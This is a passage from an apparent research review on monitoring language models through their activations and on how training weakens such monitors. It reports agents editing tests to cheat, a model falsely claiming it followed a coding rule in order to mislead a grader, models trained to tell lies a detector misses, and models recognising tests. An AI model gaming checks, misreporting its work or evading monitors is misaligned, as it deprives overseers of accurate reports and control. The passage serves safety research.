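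It isn't clear how much of that score depends on activations. Where the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of the cheating runs changed them. A program that compares the test file before and after would flag nearly all the cheating without reading activations, though it would also flag any honest run that changed the tests. The model that wrote the labels was also given a comparison of the old and new tests, so the labels were based partly on the same information that features of the files capture. When an agent cheats by changing a file, a developer should probably check the file first.

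One advantage of activations is that a monitor can read them while the agent is still writing, before it runs the code. Jiang and colleagues tested this by applying their detectors to partial versions of an agent's last turn, from the first 10% to the first 90%. But they measured progress through the turn, not the time left before the agent took the shortcut, which an operator needs to know to judge whether an alarm would come early enough to stop it.

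### Turning an activation into text

A reward-hacking probe checks for one thing that its developers chose in advance. Anthropic has also developed tools that describe an activation in ordinary sentences, so an investigator can learn about something nobody thought to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says these tools are needed because the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs requires interpretation.

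*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool for reading activations, made from two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder token. The software replaces that token's usual vector with the rescaled activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, without access to the text that the original model was processing.

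The second model, the reconstructor, works in the opposite direction. It is a copy of the original model, cut off at the layer from which the activation came. It reads the verbalizer's description, and a final learned step converts its last internal vector into ĥ, an estimate of the original activation h. Training tries to make the error small:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

If the activation h came from a passage about Korean court history, a description that mentions Korean history should help the reconstructor get closer to h than one that mentions cooking. Reinforcement learning therefore makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict activations more accurately from the verbalizer's descriptions.

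Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Their readers reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions did not convey 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Some of that variation may be irrelevant to monitoring, but it could also include something important.

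This training doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To make that less likely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read truncated passages and described what a language model would be thinking about at the point where each one stopped. This step alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. In early experiments without it, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Paraphrasing the finished readers' descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, so there was little sign of a private code.

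The reconstructor also lets researchers test whether a description refers to something the model uses. In one experiment, the system prompt offered Claude Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, though. A similar attempt to change a rhyme the model had planned worked only about half the time.

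### What the readers revealed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these readers in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the readers' descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the first obvious clue, a mention of vodka in the prompt. The same pattern appeared in four other transcripts with four other languages. The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's native language wasn't English.

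Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. An entropy monitor might have reacted when the language changed, but it would have given an engineer no reason to look for these examples.

A second case looked like deception. The researchers had the model solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. They did refer to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy without planning to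 deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model had worked out the answer early and relied on it. The graph contained features for numbers ending in 91 that were active before the tool ran and that outweighed the tool's result.

The readers also detected evaluation awareness, which is a model recognising that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, its written reasoning showed no suspicion of a test, but the descriptions referred to the situation as a constructed scenario.

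To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated the activations at 50 random tokens of each response into descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if any of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its text. When the researchers rewrote prompts to seem more realistic, measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11 evaluations they tried, as it should if the measure works.

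The threshold of 5% is a bit generous. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as aware, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat that 4% as roughly the level of noise. With only 50 transcripts, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only just above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. (Both of the flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, so the descriptions were reasonable even though the alarms were false.)

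Sampling 50 tokens can also miss what a model states outright. On the blackmail test, the readers detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it. The statements took up only a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, and even descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention a test.

The method later produced a clearer warning in training transcripts from another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Despite instructions not to use macros in a program, the model used one and added a line stating that it hadn't. The method's descriptions mentioned a presumed grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. A text monitor could have caught the broken rule by comparing the program with the instructions, but the text would not have shown why the model added the false statement.

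### How far to trust a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions make false claims about the original text at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly level throughout training. Most false claims had some connection to the text. For example, a description might refer to a particular historical source that the text never mentioned, although the text was on a related subject. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens.

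These checks cover only claims that someone can compare with the text. A monitor is meant to report what the model is thinking, and there is usually nothing to compare those claims with. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and then test them by other means, as they did with the attribution graph. That is sensible for an audit, but an operator who has seconds to decide whether to stop an agent may not have time for it.

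Asking the reader a direct question, such as whether the model thinks it is being tested, has problems too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained readers to answer such questions and found that rewording a question changed the readers' scores by up to ten percentage points. The readers also confidently invented answers. A question also gives the reader a hint about what to say, and the descriptions of Russian were convincing partly because nobody had asked about Russian.

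How well a text reader works can depend on which layer's activations it uses. In another test, agents had to find out why a small Claude model behaved strangely. Researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Agents with a text reader could identify the cause without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. That reader used activations from just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from readers trained at a later layer never mentioned the scoring system. The successful reader had also started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained some information about the flaws and may have added some of it to its descriptions.

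Compute is the other restriction on using these readers as monitors. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so translating every activation in a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical. A run of a million tokens, like some of those in the Hugging Face incident, would produce 500 million. An operator therefore has to choose a few tokens to translate. A probe could choose them using very little compute, but the reader would then translate only the moments that the probe had already flagged as suspicious.

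Training a reader also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

### Whether to keep looking for complete mechanisms

Lindsey's December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team says the team changed direction partly because translating activations into text was proving practical, while a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations this way. Lindsey writes that the tools aren't reliable enough yet to be a main line of defence, which fits the published results. A developer can use a tool that often gets details wrong to decide which runs to examine more closely, but shouldn't clear a run because the tool's descriptions seem innocent.

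Google DeepMind's interpretability team had argued for a similar change a year earlier. In a December 2025 post that Henry quotes, the team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those involving large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argued in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that research should be judged by measurable tasks that stand in for safety problems in current models. His first example was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began with a practical problem in testing that model. *Rogue AI agents* makes the related point that finding something interpretable in a model doesn't show that the finding improves safety more than simpler methods based on behaviour.

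Text readers have to meet this standard too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model with the full text would probably do well on the tasks they used to measure their readers' progress. They also mention a simpler way to detect evaluation awareness: asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. They prefer the reader because the model might work out the answer only when asked, or might lie. Those are good reasons to expect the reader to be better, but a pragmatic researcher would want to compare the two on the same transcripts.

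Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also make much of the case for continuing to study mechanisms, which carries some weight because they built the alternative. The verbalizer is itself a language model whose workings nobody understands. It could infer something from an activation and describe it as if the model had represented it, and no one can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder performs a much simpler operation, which leaves less room for invented content. Each description also covers only one activation, so it can't show how information combines across layers or what algorithm the model follows.

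Their most serious concern is that a model may hold information it can't put into words. A model with a backdoor, for example, might be unable to describe the trigger, even though mechanistic techniques can detect it. If a dangerous plan were stored this way, a text reader's descriptions could be accurate about everything else and never mention it. A complete account of the mechanism would include any such plan, so it could support a claim that a model has no hidden goal, which no number of harmless descriptions can do.

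The argument is sound, but nobody yet has the kind of account it applies to. Existing mechanistic tools also leave gaps, such as the error nodes in attribution graphs and the information that sparse autoencoders lose. They work poorly on long agent runs, where OpenAI and Anthropic most need monitors. For now, partial mechanisms are most useful for checking a text reader's descriptions. In the rigged-tool case, it was practical to draw one attribution graph for one answer, and the graph gave the auditors evidence that more descriptions from the same reader could not have provided.

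## What training does to the signals a monitor reads

A monitor that worked in testing can fail later because the signal it reads has changed. Ordinary training can change the signal by accident, since it improves the model at some task without taking the monitor into account. A developer can also change the signal directly by rewarding the model for getting a good reading from the monitor. And people who want to misuse a model search for inputs that pass its monitor, which is why Google DeepMind and Anthropic red-teamed their probes.

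When training changes a monitor's signals by accident, developers can often correct for this by recalibrating or retraining the monitor. Rewarding the model for good readings is riskier, because it may learn to produce them while it continues to misbehave.

### How reinforcement learning changes confidence

Much of the training that makes models good at mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each solution with the others for the same problem:

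A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the solution's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight solutions are right and earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0, each right solution gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right solutions and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

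Under this kind of reward, a model that divides its probability among ten correct solutions scores as well as one that puts it all on a single correct solution, so the reward does nothing to preserve the other nine. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* when they argue that the best possible model puts all its probability on one correct solution.

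Entropy usually falls during reinforcement learning. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model's entropy collapsed, mainly because of tokens with positive advantage, which the training makes more likely. Its entropy on the prompts also fell, and fell further for mathematics than for other subjects. A monitor that uses prompt entropy might therefore need a different correction for each kind of prompt.

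Some researchers thought that models had to lose entropy to improve. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to training runs, where R is performance and H is entropy:

R = −a exp(H) + b

According to this formula, performance rises as entropy falls and reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. But Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its original level by rewarding it whenever it dropped too low, and accuracy on competition problems still rose. It ended higher than without the extra reward. Relaxing GRPO's limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability made entropy increase. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, found that many algorithms reduce entropy and that numerical precision also significantly affects it. A monitor's developer therefore can't predict how much entropy will change just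 from knowing that the model had more reinforcement learning.

During ordinary pretraining, some Pythia models lost most of the signal that an error probe could read. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' control over their written reasoning, which could make that reasoning less reliable for a monitor that reads it.

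### What happens to an old threshold

Ma and colleagues measured the effect on confidence by training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and testing it on a mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. (They define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but that would be close to zero for a long solution, so these figures probably use some kind of average.)

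Suppose a monitor flags answers with confidence below 0.80, about one standard deviation below the original average. After training, 0.80 is more than five standard deviations below the new average. If the variance describes the spread across answers, the monitor would then flag at most about 3% of them, whatever the shape of the distribution.

Many more answers than that were wrong. Ma and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and measured overconfidence as

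PCE = Σ (share of answers in group) × (confidence − accuracy)

summed only over the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. This positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Confidence can't exceed 1, so a PCE of 0.362 means that at least 36% of the answers were wrong. Even if every flag were correct, the old threshold would catch no more than about one error in twelve.

Setting a new threshold helps only if the model is still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. Settings that reduced entropy further also made the overconfidence worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found that this kind of training makes confidence less reliable for ranking right answers above wrong ones. On two Qwen models,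 a modified objective prevented this while matching or exceeding GRPO's accuracy.

Some signal can survive training, though. In a GRPO run with Qwen2.5-7B, *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) found that wrong solutions consistently had higher average entropy than right ones. The developer still has to measure the monitor's AUROC on the trained model, because a difference in averages doesn't show how much the two groups overlap. Overall entropy can't replace this check. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that it may fall because the model makes fewer errors, writes less redundant text or has lost other correct ways to solve a problem.

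Another approach is to train a better measure of confidence. Ma and colleagues had the model state its confidence after each solution and rewarded those tokens separately, based on how closely that confidence matched the actual success rate. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, while accuracy matched ordinary GRPO. The separation mattered because two earlier methods that combined the goals had improved calibration but lost accuracy. A monitor could use this stated confidence in place of entropy. The stated confidence affects the reward, but the reward rises only when that confidence is accurate, not when it merely looks safe.

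### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tests what happens when a model can get more reward by telling lies that a detector misses. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with background information, a question about it, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the background. In one example, the background is that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company's finance chief asks an AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened.

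The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the dataset and used it to help label the rest. They simulated labellers who prefer a lie unless the detector exposes it, giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. The chance that a labeller preferred the lie was

P(lie preferred) = exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

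which is 73% for an undetected lie. For a detected one, the formula gives 12%, although the paper says 5%. In either case, the most rewarding strategy is to tell lies that the detector misses.

They then trained models on these preferences in two ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is off-policy, so the model learns from a fixed set of answers it didn't write during training. GRPO is on-policy, so the model writes new answers and learns from their scores, which came from a separate reward model trained on the labelled preferences. On-policy training gives a model far more opportunity to discover which answers earn a high reward.

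GRPO also included a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference model. Training maximises

J = R − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀),  D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the reference model's. Suppose the reference model tells a particular lie 1% of the time and the new model always tells it. The divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. If the lie earns one point more than the truth, it pays when β is 0.1, because the penalty is only 0.46. It doesn't pay when β is 0.3, because the penalty is 1.38.

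The result depended strongly on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it caught during labelling. The table gives three examples, in which GPT-4o judged which answers were lies.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% to 75% of them. These models almost always evaded the detector used in their training. With DPO, the share rose gradually and stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 91% of answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, especially the low ones. This disagreement can't explain the difference between 8% and 93%.

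The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was weak. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, GRPO models told undetected lies about 90% of the time when the penalty's coefficient, β, was below 0.05, and lying fell towards zero as β increased. When the detector caught about 91%, changing β made much less difference. With DPO, β made no significant difference.

A developer can make the detector catch more lies by lowering its threshold. Here, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% increased the share of lies caught from about 68% to about 91%. On 60,000 truthful answers, that means about 600 false alarms instead of 60, which might be manageable for a single round of labelling. A monitor on live traffic usually needs a much lower false positive rate, so a threshold that suits deployment could be dangerous to use in training.

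The encouraging results may not hold for stronger systems. With the same detector, a more accurate reward model generally led to more lying, probably because it was better able to identify the rare lies the detector missed. Honesty in some runs may therefore have depended on the reward model missing these lies too. Modern training of reasoning models also tends to use smaller KL penalties.

The detector always read the original model's activations, even when scoring a trained model's answers. The experiment therefore shows how training affected the answers, but not whether a model would learn to change its own activations to evade a monitor.

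### Using probe scores as rewards

Two other groups used probe scores in training and then checked whether probes still worked on the trained model.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct or retract its own false claims. One set of probes found doubtful claims, and another scored the model's attempts to fix them. Only the second set supplied rewards. During training, those probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same safeguard when training a model to write practice problems.

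The trained model and the probes that found doubtful claims together reduced false claims by 58%, though only 10 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims in the first place. Rewards from the probes cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for rewards from a large language model with web search.

To see whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model, Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 attempted fixes. The chosen fixes succeeded about equally often whether the probes read the original model or the trained one. This was one run of 360 training steps, and they say further optimisation could change the result. The probes that found doubtful claims flagged 56% to 61% of the false claims after training. There is no comparable figure from before training, so this doesn't show whether the probes had become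 less accurate.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used Gemma-3-1B for a more direct comparison. The model wrote five replies to each prompt, and either a text classifier or probes selected the least and most toxic ones. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the less toxic reply. The table shows how well probes not used in training could still detect toxicity afterward, and how well newly trained probes did.

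| What selected the replies | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of old probes not used in training | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of replies were toxic. The probes did worst after training with the text classifier, even though that training never used a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that probes read. It's also possible that training with the text classifier left fewer obviously toxic replies, so the remaining ones were harder to detect. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts and one training run, so the difference between 11% and 14% is only three replies.

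In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz added the probe's score to the training loss, so that training could adjust the activations directly. Probes used this way had an AUROC between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the score. Newly trained probes reached at least 0.957, so the activations still contained the information. However, adding the score hardly changed the model's behaviour. Training on toxic comments raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the score and to 35% with it. The training pressure may therefore have been too weak to test the probes properly.

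The type of probe may also matter. Wehner and Fritz cite a study by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models learned to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, but that probes using attention or a maximum over tokens resisted evasion. The probe Google selected has both features, although its developers chose them to handle long prompts.

### Whether circuits would hold up better

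A model can satisfy a threshold on a single number in many ways. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers reads one direction, so changes in the 4,095 directions orthogonal to it don't affect its score. The experiments with GRPO show that entropy is also easy to change without changing what the model does.

A circuit might be harder to evade. Suppose a behaviour B can occur only when a mechanism M is active:

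P(M active | B) = 1

A monitor that reliably detects M would then catch every case of B. If training suppressed M and so prevented the alarm, it would also remove B.

It is hard to show that only mechanism M could produce behaviour B. If researchers switch off M and B disappears, they have shown that M is necessary in the current model on the inputs they tested. But training changes the model, so the argument requires M to be necessary in every model that training could produce, which an ablation can't show.

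Even current models often have more than one circuit that can produce the same behavior. When Mehrbod and colleagues switched off their best jailbreak circuit, the model still failed to refuse many harmful prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted different circuits that performed the same task about equally well. Training can also move a mechanism. When Huang and colleagues randomly switched off attention heads during training, models that had relied on a few heads for refusals learned to use more heads for them.

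A model may need certain information without needing any particular circuit to represent it. A model that lies deliberately presumably has to represent the truth somewhere, but training could move that representation to a different layer or direction. A monitor tied to the old circuit would fail, while a newly trained probe might find the information again. This is a reason to retrain monitors after a model update, whether they use circuits or probes.

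Circuits could still have an advantage if building an alternative takes a lot of training. A KL penalty might prevent the change, and it may be easier to train a model to stop misbehaving than for it to develop a new mechanism. Prasad and colleagues interpret their results similarly, saying that the desired behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe.

None of the experiments above trained a model against a circuit-based monitor, so they provide no direct evidence that circuits hold up better. Cundy and Gleave built a detector from SAE features, but it was less accurate than their linear probe, and a set of features isn't a circuit. Keenan and colleagues came closest, but they tested their functional attribution method on a model that had learned to evade a Mahalanobis detector, not the method itself. A useful test would start with a probe and a circuit-based monitor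 that initially catch the same share of a behaviour, train models against each, and measure how much undetected misbehaviour remains.

### Keeping monitors independent of training

A developer who uses a detector in training can reduce the risk by keeping a second detector out of training. Cundy and Gleave recommend this, along with detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, off-policy training and a strong KL penalty towards an honest model. Taylor is stricter and advises keeping the most informative and fragile signals out of training entirely. The second detector should also read something different from the first, because two probes trained on the same data could fail together.

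Developers can also try to make a model easier to monitor without rewarding it for passing a monitor's checks. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that requires no labels or monitor and rewards written reasoning for containing information about the model's output. Monitoring improved in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor. In models without such damage, the training also helped probes and text monitors predict unsafe responses. A model can't earn the reward just by not setting off a particular monitor, though the reward could still have side effects.

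A monitor can influence training even if its score is never part of the reward. If developers change the training data and retrain until an alarm stops, they are selecting for models that pass the monitor. This selection pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning on the monitor's score. Choosing whichever of eight checkpoints raises the fewest alarms conveys at most three bits of information about the monitor, while a reinforcement learning run may score many thousands of answers. But the pressure adds up if developers repeat this many times, so they should record which monitors influenced their decisions.

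OpenAI faces this problem because its system monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. Its published approach includes monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion". Monitoring a training run is compatible with that aim as long as the agent isn't penalized for triggering alarms, which would teach it what to hide. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also lists monitoring during training and deployment as a way of measuring alignment, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. This gives the company another reason to keep the monitors' verdicts out of the reward, since a fall in alarms is good evidence of better behaviour only if the model wasn't trained to avoid them.
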